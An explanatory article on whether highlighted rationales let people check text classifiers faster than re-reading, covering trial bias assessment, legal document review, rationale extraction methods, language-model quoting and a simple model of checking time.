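# Can people check a text classifier faster from highlighted evidence than by re-reading the text?

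## What is a rationale, and what can a person check with it?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. For example, spam filters classify email, and moderation systems sort comments into "toxic" and "not toxic". Classifiers make mistakes, so when a wrong label could have serious consequences, somebody has to check the labels, and the simplest way is to read the text again. Some systems give the checker less to read by displaying a passage from the text next to the label as the reason for it. The passage is useful if it saves the checker time and the checker still notices wrong labels.

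In medicine, for example, researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the trials of a treatment, have to judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design or conduct could have distorted its result. One of the things they check is the blinding of outcome assessment, that is, whether the people who measured the patients' results knew who had received which treatment. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, trained a small neural network to make this judgment from the full text of trial reports. For one report, it correctly returned the label "low risk of bias" along with a single sentence, "The study was performed double blind". The reports were about 300 sentences long, so a reviewer who could settle the matter from that one sentence would skip nearly all the reading.

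A classifier usually computes a number before it gives a label. RobotReviewer, a free tool that includes Zhang and colleagues' network, computes a probability for each report. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* explains that a probability below 0.5 is labelled "low risk" and one above 0.5 "high or unclear". Reports at 0.04 and 0.46 therefore get the same label, though the model is much more confident about the first. A confident label can still be wrong. On blinding of outcome assessment, the 2016 network matched the reference label for about 70% of reports, while two human experts, on a smaller sample, matched each other for about 83%. Models in 2026 are far stronger than that network, but disagreement between experts is harder to remove, and it makes it less clear what counts as a right label for this kind of judgment.

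### Rationales and their near relatives

A rationale is a part of the input text offered as the reason for a label. A highlight is a rationale marked inside the full text, which stays readable. Someone checking the label can read on from a highlight into the next sentence, but has to look up the context if the passage is shown alone.

Researchers use different terms for a rationale. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call the extracted text a "highlight", regardless of how a system displays it. They note that some researchers avoid "rationale" because it suggests human-like intent, and that people who work on fact-checking say "evidence". The extracts range from single words to whole paragraphs.

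Researchers also disagree about how much a rationale should contain. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (*Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, 2016) want short, coherent pieces of text that are enough on their own to produce the same prediction as the full text. Carton, Mei and Resnick (*Extractive Adversarial Networks*, 2018), who studied personal attacks in online comments, object that the shortest sufficient extract shows a moderator only part of what is objectionable in a comment. They want every attack marked, including those the classifier doesn't need for its prediction.

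A free-text explanation gives a reason in new words. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of two sentences, one about a dog running on a race track and one about the dog running around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, which the input does not state. Such explanations read well and can bring in outside knowledge, but the checker must find out whether the text supports them. A sentence copied from a trial report is at least known to be in the report, though it can mislead when context is missing.

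Unlike a rationale, a summary condenses what a document is about, whatever the label, so a good summary of a drug trial might leave out blinding altogether. A word-importance heat map scores each word and colours it by that score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered more to the model's decision. The reader still has to work out what reason, if any, the coloured words give. The difference between a heat map and a rationale is small, since keeping only the high-scoring words turns one into the other.

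### From teaching machines to informing people

Rationales were first used to train classifiers. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) used 1,800 movie reviews already labelled positive or negative. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases that gave reasons to see or avoid the film. They then made several copies of each review, deleting one highlighted phrase from each copy, and trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, to classify the copies less confidently than the original. If *x* represents the words of a positive review, *v* those of a copy and *w* the weights, training pushes towards *w·x* − *w·v* ≥ *μ*, where *μ* is the minimum drop in score that deleting the phrase should cause.

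Accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a separate timing test, most annotators took roughly twice as long to mark phrases and choose a label as to choose the label alone. People were spending extra time to improve the machine's accuracy, whereas highlights are now meant to save people time.

Researchers only gradually began to use rationales to inform human readers. By 2010 Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie could generate rationales automatically. Zhang and colleagues still trained on sentences that people had marked, but they also proposed showing the top-scoring sentences alongside each prediction. Lei and colleagues dropped the human marking and trained their model to select words using the ratings alone. In their example, a beer review gets five stars for appearance, and the rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Their stated motive was that people in fields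 such as medicine need to be able to check the basis of a prediction before they act on it.

### What proponents expect

Carton and colleagues write that explanatory models could help moderators make "quicker and more consistent decisions" about removing comments. Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument for lawyers in *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*. Attorneys in a lawsuit must find the "responsive" documents, which are those that fall within the other side's request. A single responsive passage makes the whole document responsive, so if software could locate that passage, attorneys could skip the rest. The documents in their test averaged 970 words, and showing the four best-scoring 50-word snippets would have spared the reader 720 to 845 of those words. In 76% of documents, the snippets overlapped the passage that an attorney had marked.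 But nobody timed an attorney or tested whether attorneys would have spotted the documents that the software had labelled wrongly. Mahoney (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, repeats the expectation that attorneys "could easily evaluate" the model's decisions in this way.

Systematic reviewers hope to work faster "without sacrificing reliability", as Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) put it in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*. The paper cites an estimate that an experienced reviewer takes about 20 minutes per article. *RoBuster*, a 2026 collection of trial reports with the relevant passages marked, reports that manual assessment can take hours per trial.

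Reviewers often disagree about the same trial. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* suggests that software might also make them more consistent by standardising how they assess trials. But reviewers also become more consistent when they all accept the same suggestion, even if it is wrong.

### Three questions for the checker

A reviewer who sees the label "low risk of bias" and the sentence about double blinding can ask whether the label is right, whether the sentence supports the label, and whether the model relied on the sentence. The sentence supports the label if its being true would make the label more likely to be right. Variations on the example show that these three questions can have different answers.

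A highlighted sentence can be a fair reason for a label that is still wrong. For example, a trial might be labelled "low risk" because its report says it was "double blind", a term that Lang and Stroup (2020) point out in *Who knew?* has no standard definition. They cite a study in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups that they believed such a trial would blind. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a survey of trial authors about 200 trials reported as double blind. Their answers yielded 18 combinations of groups actually blinded, and about one trial in five had left participants, healthcare providers or data collectors unblinded. So a report can call a trial double blind, and reasonably lead a reader to choose "low risk", even though the nurse who scored the patients' pain also handed out the drug and knew who got it.

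Re-reading the article would have caught that error only if the article mentions the nurse. Lang and Stroup cite a study of 83 double-blind trials in which 41 reports named no blinded group. When the full text omits this information, even careful re-reading can't reveal the error, so an error should count against the highlight only if the unmarked text would have exposed it.

The system can also give the right label but highlight a passage that doesn't support it. Suppose it correctly labels the report "low risk" and highlights a sentence saying that a computer generated the random sequence. That sentence is about how the trial allocated patients to treatments, which falls under another heading, and the real evidence is two pages later. A checker who overturns the label because the passage is irrelevant introduces a mistake. People also don't always agree on what a passage supports. Zaidan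 and colleagues found four cases where one annotator marked a passage as evidence for a positive label and another marked part of it as evidence for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

A person will find it harder to check whether the classifier relied on the highlighted sentence. The label may be right and the sentence may be a good reason for it, even if the classifier responded to the word "placebo" throughout the article. In that case, deleting the sentence would not change the output. Zhang and colleagues hold that their top-ranked sentences influenced the label most "by construction", because the network weights each sentence by its estimated chance of being a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating every such claim as unproven until someone tests it. Some caution is reasonable here because the network adds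 up all the weighted sentences, so the top-ranked one may be a small share of the total in a long article.

A classifier can also rely on text that doesn't support its label. Lang and Stroup mention that literature searches for "blinded" trials also return dozens of papers about loss of sight. A classifier could make the same mistake, labeling a trial "low risk" because the trial excluded patients who were blind in one eye, and present that sentence as its rationale. The label might be right by luck, but the irrelevant rationale would warn the checker to read further.

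Plausibility is how well a rationale convinces people or matches what they would have marked themselves, and faithfulness is how well it shows what the model's decision depended on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing whether or not the model was correct, so a plausible rationale doesn't show that the label is right. Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse the two properties. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a rationale, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

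How much faithfulness matters depends on what the checker is deciding. A reviewer who needs the correct label for one trial doesn't need a faithful rationale if the passage is good evidence. Someone deciding whether to let the classifier label the next thousand trials unchecked has more reason to care about faithfulness, because a classifier that responds to "placebo" will mislabel trials where the word appears without proper blinding, or the reverse.

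### Three tasks that studies set

Studies of highlights give people different tasks, but writers often cite the results as if they measured the same thing. In assisted labelling, people choose a label themselves with the highlights in view, and they may also see the model's label. In verification, people decide whether the label the model gave is right. In forward simulation, people see the input and the explanation and predict the model's output.

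Suppose again that the nurse knew who received the drug and that the classifier outputs "low risk" because of the phrase "double blind". A participant who reads the highlighted sentence and answers "low risk" has guessed the model's output correctly. In an assisted labelling study the same answer would be wrong, and in a verification study it would be wrong to accept the label. Participants can therefore score high at guessing the model's output while catching none of its errors. Guessing speed also doesn't show whether highlights save time, because that requires comparing assisted labelling with labelling from scratch, or verification with checking the label against the full text.

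Some designs are close to the border between assisted labelling and verification. Soboczenski and colleagues gave reviewers articles with labels and highlights already filled in, which the reviewers could approve or amend. This counts as assisted labelling because the reviewers decided the final label, but much of their work resembled verification.

A rationale can help people verify a model's labels without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels that came with highlighted punctuation, and they would catch more errors than before. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers.

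## How does a system pick out the passage?

How much a highlight reveals about a classifier depends on how the system produced it. Some systems learn from passages that people have marked. Others let the classifier read only the selected passage. A third kind deletes pieces of the text and measures how the output changes. Language models can also write out the passage along with the label. None of these methods guarantees that the passage justifies the label.

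### Learning from passages that people marked

Reviewers who assess trials often record the sentence behind their judgment. Zhang and colleagues used such sentences to train their network, which processes an article as follows:

1. It turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and slides pattern detectors over three, four or five words at a time. The strongest response of each detector goes into a single vector for the sentence.
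2. From that vector it estimates the probability that the sentence is a reason for "low risk", a reason for "high or unclear risk", or neither.
3. It multiplies each sentence vector by the larger of the first two probabilities and adds up the results. If *x*ⱼ is the vector of sentence *j*, the vector for the whole article is Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · max(*p*ⱼ(low), *p*ⱼ(high)).
4. It computes the label from this sum.

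The system can then display the sentences with the highest probabilities. Training starts with step 2, using the marked sentences, and then moves on to the labels. Marked sentences are scarce. For blinding of outcome assessment, there was about one for every five of these 300-sentence articles. The researchers therefore trained step 2 on equal numbers of each kind of sentence, so that the network could not do well by answering "neither" every time.

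Zhang and colleagues' network was more accurate when it was trained on sentences that people had marked. A version that learned the sentence weights from the article labels alone reached 63% accuracy on blinding of outcome assessment, compared with 70% for the network trained with marked sentences. On movie reviews, the accuracies were 87% and 90%.

The top-ranked sentence has the largest weight in the sum, but the other sentences can together outweigh it. If it has a weight of 0.9 and each of the other 299 has a weight of 0.02, the others total about 6, more than six times the weight of the displayed sentence. Step 3 also uses the larger of two probabilities, so a sentence that supports "high risk" can have a large weight in an article that the network labels "low risk". A system that ranks sentences by this weight might therefore display evidence against its own label, which would be useful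 to somebody checking it.

The method also needs people to mark passages, which Mahoney (2023) considers impractical in legal work because marking takes longer than labelling the document. The remaining methods can work without marked passages.

### Letting the classifier read only the passage

Lei and colleagues split the classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and decides for each word whether to keep it. A predictor then receives only the kept words and produces the output, in their case the rating of a beer. Write *z*ₜ = 1 if the selector keeps word *t* and 0 if it drops it. Training then tries to minimise this cost:

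(prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ · (number of kept words) + λ₂ · Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term makes the kept words sufficient for a good prediction. The second penalises the number of words kept. The third penalises scattered words by counting the switches between keeping and dropping. In a ten-word sentence, keeping the third, fourth and fifth words takes two switches, while keeping the third, sixth and ninth takes six. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews, so the penalty is 3λ₁ + 4λ₁ = 7λ₁ for the unbroken phrase and 3λ₁ + 12λ₁ = 15λ₁ for the scattered words.

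The selector was tested on about 1,000 reviews in which people had noted what each sentence was about. When the model predicted the appearance rating, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A comparison model that ranked words by attention weights (the weights a network gives to words when it combines them) scored 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate.

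These results depended on how the training data was selected. A beer that smells good usually tastes good too, so a model can predict the smell rating from a sentence about taste. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews whose ratings for different qualities diverged. A classifier trained on ordinary data may well pick a passage that predicts the label without being a reason for it.

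The model is hard to train. Neural networks normally learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the error. This requires the output to change smoothly, but a word is either in or out. Computing the average cost over all possible selections would avoid the problem, but a review of 145 words, the average length here, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, or about 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few selections at random from the selector's probabilities and use the identity

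∇E[cost(*z*)] = E[cost(*z*) · ∇log *p*(*z*)],

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of selection *z* and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the selector's weights. In effect, training makes costly selections less likely and cheap ones more likely. The estimate is noisy because it depends on the few selections that happened to come up. Meanwhile the predictor is learning from whatever the selector gives it, so a bad start for one network can hold back the other.

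In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) measured how unstable this is. They rebuilt the method with BERT, a standard language model at the time, and trained it five times from different random starting points. On short movie-review sentences, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false labels, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The selector also tended to end up keeping all of the text or none of it.

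Their own method, FRESH, avoids the problem by training the parts one after another:

1. A support model learns to classify the full texts. The system then scores the importance of each word, using the model's attention weights or its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word.
2. An extractor keeps the *k* words with the highest scores, or the unbroken stretch of *k* words with the highest total.
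3. A new predictor learns the task from the extracts alone.

No part needs an error signal from a later one, so each can be trained in the ordinary way. The table gives average F1 scores, using the better of two variants of the older method and the best of four variants of FRESH.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
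| Topic of news items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Treatment effects in trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Answers to reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A classifier that reads only an extract loses little accuracy on long movie reviews but more on single sentences, where 20% of the text is three or four words. People could also label many texts from such extracts, though less reliably on the reading questions.

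Both methods guarantee that the predictor never receives the words outside the extract. If the extract is "The study was performed double blind", the word "placebo" elsewhere in the article cannot affect the predictor directly, but it can affect the choice of extract, because the selector or support model processes the whole article. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, warn that the selection itself may pass hidden information to the predictor. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why it chose an extract or how the predictor used it. The length also does not adapt to the evidence. At 10%, a 349-word abstract yields about 35 words, whether the relevant statement is five words long or eighty.

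The guarantee can lead to a wrong label. A predictor limited to the "double blind" sentence cannot use a statement two pages later that the nurse who scored the patients' pain knew who got the drug. A person who sees the extract highlighted in the full text could still find that statement.

### Marking the minimum or marking everything

The loss function of Lei and colleagues favours minimal extraction. It penalises every word kept, so once the kept words are enough for a good prediction, a second insult in a comment should stay unmarked. High-recall extraction aims to mark every attack. Carton and colleagues had people annotate comments, and 29% of the comments with any attack had more than one.

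Carton and colleagues add a second predictor, which is trained to predict the label from only the words that the selector left out. The selector's loss then includes an extra term, the squared difference between the second predictor's output on the leftover text and its output on a blank text. If an insult remains in the leftover text, the second predictor can detect it, so the two outputs differ and the loss rises. The selector can lower the loss by adding the insult to the rationale. Researchers call this an adversarial layer because the two networks are trained towards opposite goals.

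However, the second predictor could detect attacks from the gaps in the leftover text rather than from the remaining words, because a gap shows that the selector removed something, which suggests an attack. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the pattern of gaps between comments for half of each training batch, giving inoffensive comments the gaps of offensive ones and the reverse. They also set the main predictor's output for an empty rationale to 0.05 instead of roughly 0.5, since a comment with nothing to highlight is probably not an attack.

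They compared the results with the words that a majority of student annotators had highlighted:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model of Lei and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| With the new default output | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| With the adversarial layer as well | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Average human annotator | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Recall is the share of the words the annotators highlighted that the model also marked, and precision is the share of the words the model marked that the annotators had highlighted. The adversarial layer raised recall from 0.49 to 0.58 without lowering precision, and label accuracy stayed at 95%. The model still missed about four in ten of the words the annotators highlighted, so a moderator could not assume that the unmarked part of a comment was harmless.

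The original model's passages were less minimal than its cost function suggests. Carton and colleagues took the version with the new default output and deleted its marked phrases one at a time. In 65% of cases the deletion lowered the cost, so the phrase had been unnecessary. They explain this as hedging, because the selector does better on average by including some phrases it doesn't need than by risking leaving out one it does. Neither kind of extraction guarantees that its passage is complete or is the shortest sufficient one.

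A minimal passage is quicker to read, but a checker often needs to see the evidence against the label too. In principle the adversarial term encourages the selector to mark both, because it is squared and penalises leftover evidence in either direction. If left unmarked, the sentence about the nurse would push the second predictor towards "high risk", and the penalty would train the selector to mark it. But Carton and colleagues only tested a one-sided task, where comments either contain attacks or don't, so their results don't show whether the method finds contrary evidence.

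### Deleting text and measuring the effect

A system can also experiment on the classifier without changing it. The table shows an invented four-sentence trial report, which a classifier labels "low risk" with probability 0.80. The system deletes one sentence at a time and runs the classifier again. A sentence's removal score is the drop in probability divided by the original probability, or zero if the probability goes up.

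| Deleted sentence | Probability of "low risk" | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0.80 | |
| A computer generated the random sequence. | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| The study was performed double blind. | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The placebo looked identical to the drug. | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| The nurse who scored pain knew who got the drug. | 0.90 | 0 |

The system would highlight the sentence about double blinding. The sentence about the nurse gets a score of zero, although it is the best reason to doubt the label and removing it raises the classifier's probability to 0.90. If the system also displayed sentences whose removal raises the probability, the checker would see it.

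Deleting one sentence at a time can also understate how much a sentence matters. Suppose that deleting the second and third sentences together lowers the probability to 0.30. That is a drop of 0.50, but the drops from deleting each sentence separately add up to only 0.28, because each sentence partly makes up for the loss of the other. If an article mentions double blinding in both the abstract and the methods section, deleting only one mention may barely change the probability.

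Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a widely used tool, in 2016. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random combination of words deleted, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates those outputs for this one text. A word's weight is positive if it favours the label and negative if it counts against it, so LIME could highlight the sentence about the nurse. But a weighted sum cannot fully represent how two sentences reinforce each other. When Carton and colleagues used LIME to find personal attacks, it marked at least part of 96% of the attacking phrases, but people had highlighted only 29% of the words it marked. Its F1 score was 0.33, lower than that of every version of the selector model.

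Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019) ranked whole snippets instead of words in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*. The researchers came from a law firm and from a consultancy that had built the method into its own product. They trained a simple classifier on documents from a finished lawsuit and cut each responsive document into overlapping snippets of 50, 100 or 200 words. They scored each snippet in three ways: by running the classifier on it alone, by the removal score defined above, and by adding up the weights of the classifier's most important keywords in it.

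Attorneys had already marked the passage that made each document responsive, so the researchers could compute recall, defined here as the share of documents in which a top-ranked snippet overlapped the marked passage. They computed it for the documents the classifier would have flagged at a typical setting.

| Snippets shown | Snippet scored alone | Removal score | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one, 50 words | 33% | 33% | 16% |
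| Best five, 50 words | 67% | 63% | 54% |
| Best one, 200 words | 54% | 54% | 34% |
| Best five, 200 words | 87% | 85% | 82% |

The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because the attorney would still be reading most of the document. The average document yielded ten 200-word snippets, each overlapping the next by half, so it had about 1,100 words. Five of those snippets cover between 600 and 1,000 words. Five 50-word snippets cover at most 250 words, but they miss the marked passage in a third of documents.

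It is also unclear what counts as a match. Mahoney and colleagues define it in one place as an overlap of more than half of the longer text, and in another as half of the shorter text. The marked passages averaged about 50 words, so a 200-word snippet could not share more than half its words with a typical passage. The high recall for long snippets therefore only makes sense under the looser, shorter-text rule, which would count a six-word overlap with a ten-word passage as a match.

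Mahoney and colleagues conclude that for at least a third of documents, reviewers would need to read only the 50-word snippet. But reviewers would not know in advance which documents these were, so they would have to judge from each snippet whether it was enough. The experiment did not test that judgment, or any documents that the classifier had flagged by mistake.

The same scores can reveal documents that the classifier wrongly rejected. Mahoney and colleagues trained a model to find emails about manatee protection in the public correspondence of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One email chain scored 35 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50. A snippet about boat races in manatee habitat scored 87 on its own, and the rest of the chain scored 3. The chain did concern manatees, but a long administrative discussion had lowered its overall score.

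In 2023, Mahoney tried to improve the ranking without marked passages. The document classifier picked out high-scoring snippets, which were then used to train a second classifier specifically for snippets. In one lawsuit, deleting the second classifier's top snippets lowered the average document score by 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the original classifier. The second classifier's snippets contained about twice as many words, which explains part of the larger drop. In another lawsuit, there was no difference. Since there were no marked passages, the experiment could not show whether an attorney would have found the new snippets more convincing.

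Deletion works with any classifier and doesn't reduce accuracy, because the label still comes from the original model and the full text. The score measures how much that model's output changes when a sentence is removed. It doesn't prove that the model ignored a low-scoring sentence or that a high-scoring one is good evidence.

### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

A language model can be instructed to give both a label and the passage that supports it. The software then has to find that passage in the document before it can highlight it. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the existing techniques into three groups. In tagging, the model repeats the entire text and puts markers around the relevant passages. In indexing, it gives the positions where a passage starts and ends. In matching, it writes out the passage and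 the software searches for it in the text.

The researchers compared the techniques on tasks such as finding names and grammatical errors, using models small enough to run locally. Indexing did badly because language models are poor at counting characters. On names, the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 28 out of 100 with plain indexing, 70 when the researchers inserted position numbers into the text, and 83 with tagging. Tagging was the most consistent technique overall, but it takes a lot of computation for long documents. To mark the six words "The study was performed double blind" in a typical trial report, the model would have to write out some 3,000 words.

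Matching takes less computation, but it fails if the model alters the quote. Models tend to correct typos, change capital letters and tidy punctuation. In one of the examples, the input had "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens", and an exact search found nothing. Also, if a short quote occurs several times in a document, the software can't determine which occurrence the model quoted.

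Semin and colleagues prevent copying errors by restricting what the model can write. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and chooses each one from a list of candidates. When the model starts a quote, their method removes every candidate that doesn't occur in the document. It then allows only tokens that continue the passage from the chosen point, or a closing quotation mark. This guarantees that the finished quote occurs in the document. The method requires control over the model's token choices, so they recommend it for models that users run themselves.

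Users of other models can check the quote afterwards. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen language models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quote to every claim. A program then looked for each quote in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting and accepting an ellipsis in the middle. At least 94% of quotes passed for eleven of the models, and between 66% and 79% passed for three smaller models.

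Most current models can copy accurately, but accurate quotes often didn't fully support the claims. A second language model judged whether the quotes alone supported everything in each claim, and its judgments closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. Depending on the model, between 34% and 79% of the claims with a genuine quote were fully supported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 copied practically every quote correctly, yet only 38% of its claims with quotes were fully supported. Most of the others were partially supported. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, and the quote confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week.

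The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections. When the researchers searched those sections for it, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Telling the models that quotes must cover every point of a claim also helped most of them, but their quotes still missed some of the available evidence. These figures come from question answering, where a claim may be a full sentence about dose and timing. A label such as "low risk" is a shorter claim, but it can still depend on several facts, such as who measured the outcome and whether they knew who received which treatment, and one quote may cover only some of them.

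Some methods prompt the model to mark the evidence before it answers. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) gave models of the GPT-4o generation eight worked examples. Each example repeated the question with tags around its key facts, then gave an answer with matching tags. The people who prepared the examples tagged a phrase only if the question could not be answered without it. But the models only imitated the pattern, and the method never deletes a tagged phrase to check whether the answer changes.

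Finding the quote in the document by search, or restricting which tokens the model can write, guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but not that the label depended on them, since the model has read the full text. If the model writes the label first, the quote can't have influenced the label, although the same sentence in the document may have. For a stronger guarantee, a developer could have one model extract the quote and a second model choose the label from the quote alone. This would have the advantages and drawbacks of FRESH.

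The guarantee also doesn't cover the words around the quote. If an article states that the assessors "were not blinded to treatment", the words "blinded to treatment" are a verbatim quote and pass every check described here, but they would support the wrong label if shown alone. Extending each quote to the full sentence would prevent this particular error, as would highlighting the quote in the full text, where "not" appears right before it.

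## When can a short passage settle a label, and how much time could it save?

A checker who reads "The trial enrolled adults aged 65 to 80" can accept the label "mentions older adults" without reading further. A single passage can't establish the label "does not mention older adults", because the rest of the text might mention them. The time a passage can save therefore depends on the label's meaning, the text's length, and the checker's reading speed.

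### What one passage can prove

A label of presence means that the text contains something at least once. Clarke (2019), in *Length Normalization in the Era of Neural Rankers*, describes this rule in the document collections used to compare search engines, where any relevant material makes the whole document relevant. "Responsive" in a lawsuit and "contains a personal attack" work the same way. A label of absence, such as "not relevant", means that the whole text lacks something. A label of balance, such as "mostly positive", depends on everything in the text that bears on the question.

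| Label | Example | Can one passage prove it right? | Can one passage prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | "mentions older adults" | Yes | No |
| Absence | "not responsive" | No | Yes |
| Balance | "mostly positive" | No | No |

The last column matters because a checker's job is to find wrong labels. If a document is labeled "responsive" but the highlighted passage is irrelevant, the attorney has to keep reading before overturning the label, because another passage may make the document responsive. If a document is labeled "not responsive", a single responsive paragraph is enough to overturn the label, but confirming it requires reading the whole document.

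People who mark evidence by hand face the same limit. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, compared human highlights in six datasets. In Wikipedia comments that contained a personal attack, the highlights covered 35% of the words on average. In comments without one, they covered less than 5%, because annotators were told to mark attacks and these comments had none. In another dataset, annotators judged whether a second sentence followed from a first. They marked nearly 40% of the words when it did, and 16% when the first sentence neither supported nor contradicted the second.

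### A rejected document, a mixed review and a reversed sentence

When a classifier has labelled a document "not responsive", an attorney learns nothing about the other paragraphs from a highlighted irrelevant one. The software could instead show the snippets that came closest to being responsive, so the attorney can check whether any of them is. This makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose 10 of every 100 rejected documents are really responsive. In the experiment by Mahoney and colleagues, the five best 50-word snippets overlapped the marked passage in 67% of documents. At that rate the attorney would find about 7 of the 10, and about 3 would remain among the 93 documents left, an error rate of roughly 3.5%. The true error rate is probably higher, because the 67% comes from documents that the classifier had flagged. In the wrongly rejected documents, it had missed the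 responsive passage or given it too little weight.

A film review might praise the photography and the lead actress, then complain that the plot makes no sense, the second hour drags and the ending is insulting. A system could highlight the praise to support "positive" or the complaints to support "negative", and either passage would look like a fair reason. If "mostly positive" means that more than half of the opinions are favourable, a checker would need to see seven favourable opinions in a review with twelve to be certain of the label. Reviewers often give a verdict, such as "see it anyway". If the label is defined as the reviewer's recommendation, it becomes a label of presence and that one sentence can settle it.

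In the third case, a later sentence reverses an earlier one. For example, a trial report says early on that the trial enrolled adults aged 65 to 80, then says ten paragraphs later that the investigators restricted enrolment to people under 60 after a pilot phase. The label "Mentions older adults" is still right, but "Tested the drug in older adults" may be wrong. The second label requires that nothing elsewhere in the report reverses the statement, even though it looks like a label of presence. "Low risk of bias" has the same requirement, since a later statement that a nurse was unblinded can contradict an earlier description of the trial as "double blind".

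Sometimes the word that reverses a passage's meaning is right next to it. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a film review from which a model extracted "life-affirming" but left out the "not" before it. Showing the full sentence would fix this, as it would for the clipped quote about blinding, but a system would have to show far more text to catch a reversal ten paragraphs away.

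### A simple model of the time saved

Rough arithmetic gives an idea of the possible savings. The model below comes from no published study, and its values are assumptions. If *L* is the length of the text in words and *r* the reading rate, re-reading takes

*L*/*r*.

Checking a passage of *h* words takes

*h*/*r* + *c* + *q* · *L*/*r*,

where *c* is a fixed cost for finding the passage and deciding whether it is enough, and *q* is the share of cases in which the checker gives up on the passage and reads the full text. Suppose people read 240 words a minute, or four words a second, and *c* is 5 seconds. For a 600-word text with a 40-word passage and *q* = 0.2, checking takes 10 + 5 + 30 = 45 seconds, compared with 150 for re-reading.

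| Text | Passage | Re-reading | Checking, *q* = 0 | Checking, *q* = 0.2 | Checking, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-word post | 15 words | 15 s | 9 s | 12 s | 16 s |
| 600-word article | 40 words | 150 s | 15 s | 45 s | 90 s |
| 3,000-word trial report | 40 words | 750 s | 15 s | 165 s | 390 s |

The saving on a short post is about three seconds, and it disappears if the checker falls back on the full text half the time. The Wikipedia comments in the 2020 study by Carton and colleagues are even shorter, averaging 52 words. A comment of that length takes 13 seconds to read in full, and about 12 to check from highlights if it contains an attack and the highlights cover 35% of it. Checking from highlights is faster than reading the full text only if the text has more than (*h* + *c* · *r*)/(1 − *q*) words. For a 15-word passage and *q* = 0.2, the threshold is 44 words.

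For longer texts, most of the checking time comes from the fallbacks. If the passage makes up a share *f* of the text, so that *h* = *f* · *L*, the checking time becomes *c* + (*f* + *q*) · *L*/*r*. Lengthening the passage by a tenth of the text adds as much time as ten more fallbacks per hundred texts. A longer passage therefore saves time if it lowers the fallback rate *q* by more than it raises *f*.

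The value of *q* depends on the kind of label. Suppose an attorney has to check 600-word documents, one in five of which is labeled "responsive". Each responsive label takes 45 seconds to check. The other four in five documents are labeled as containing nothing responsive, so an attorney who wants certainty must read them in full, at 150 seconds each. The average is 129 seconds per document, only 14% less than reading every document in full.

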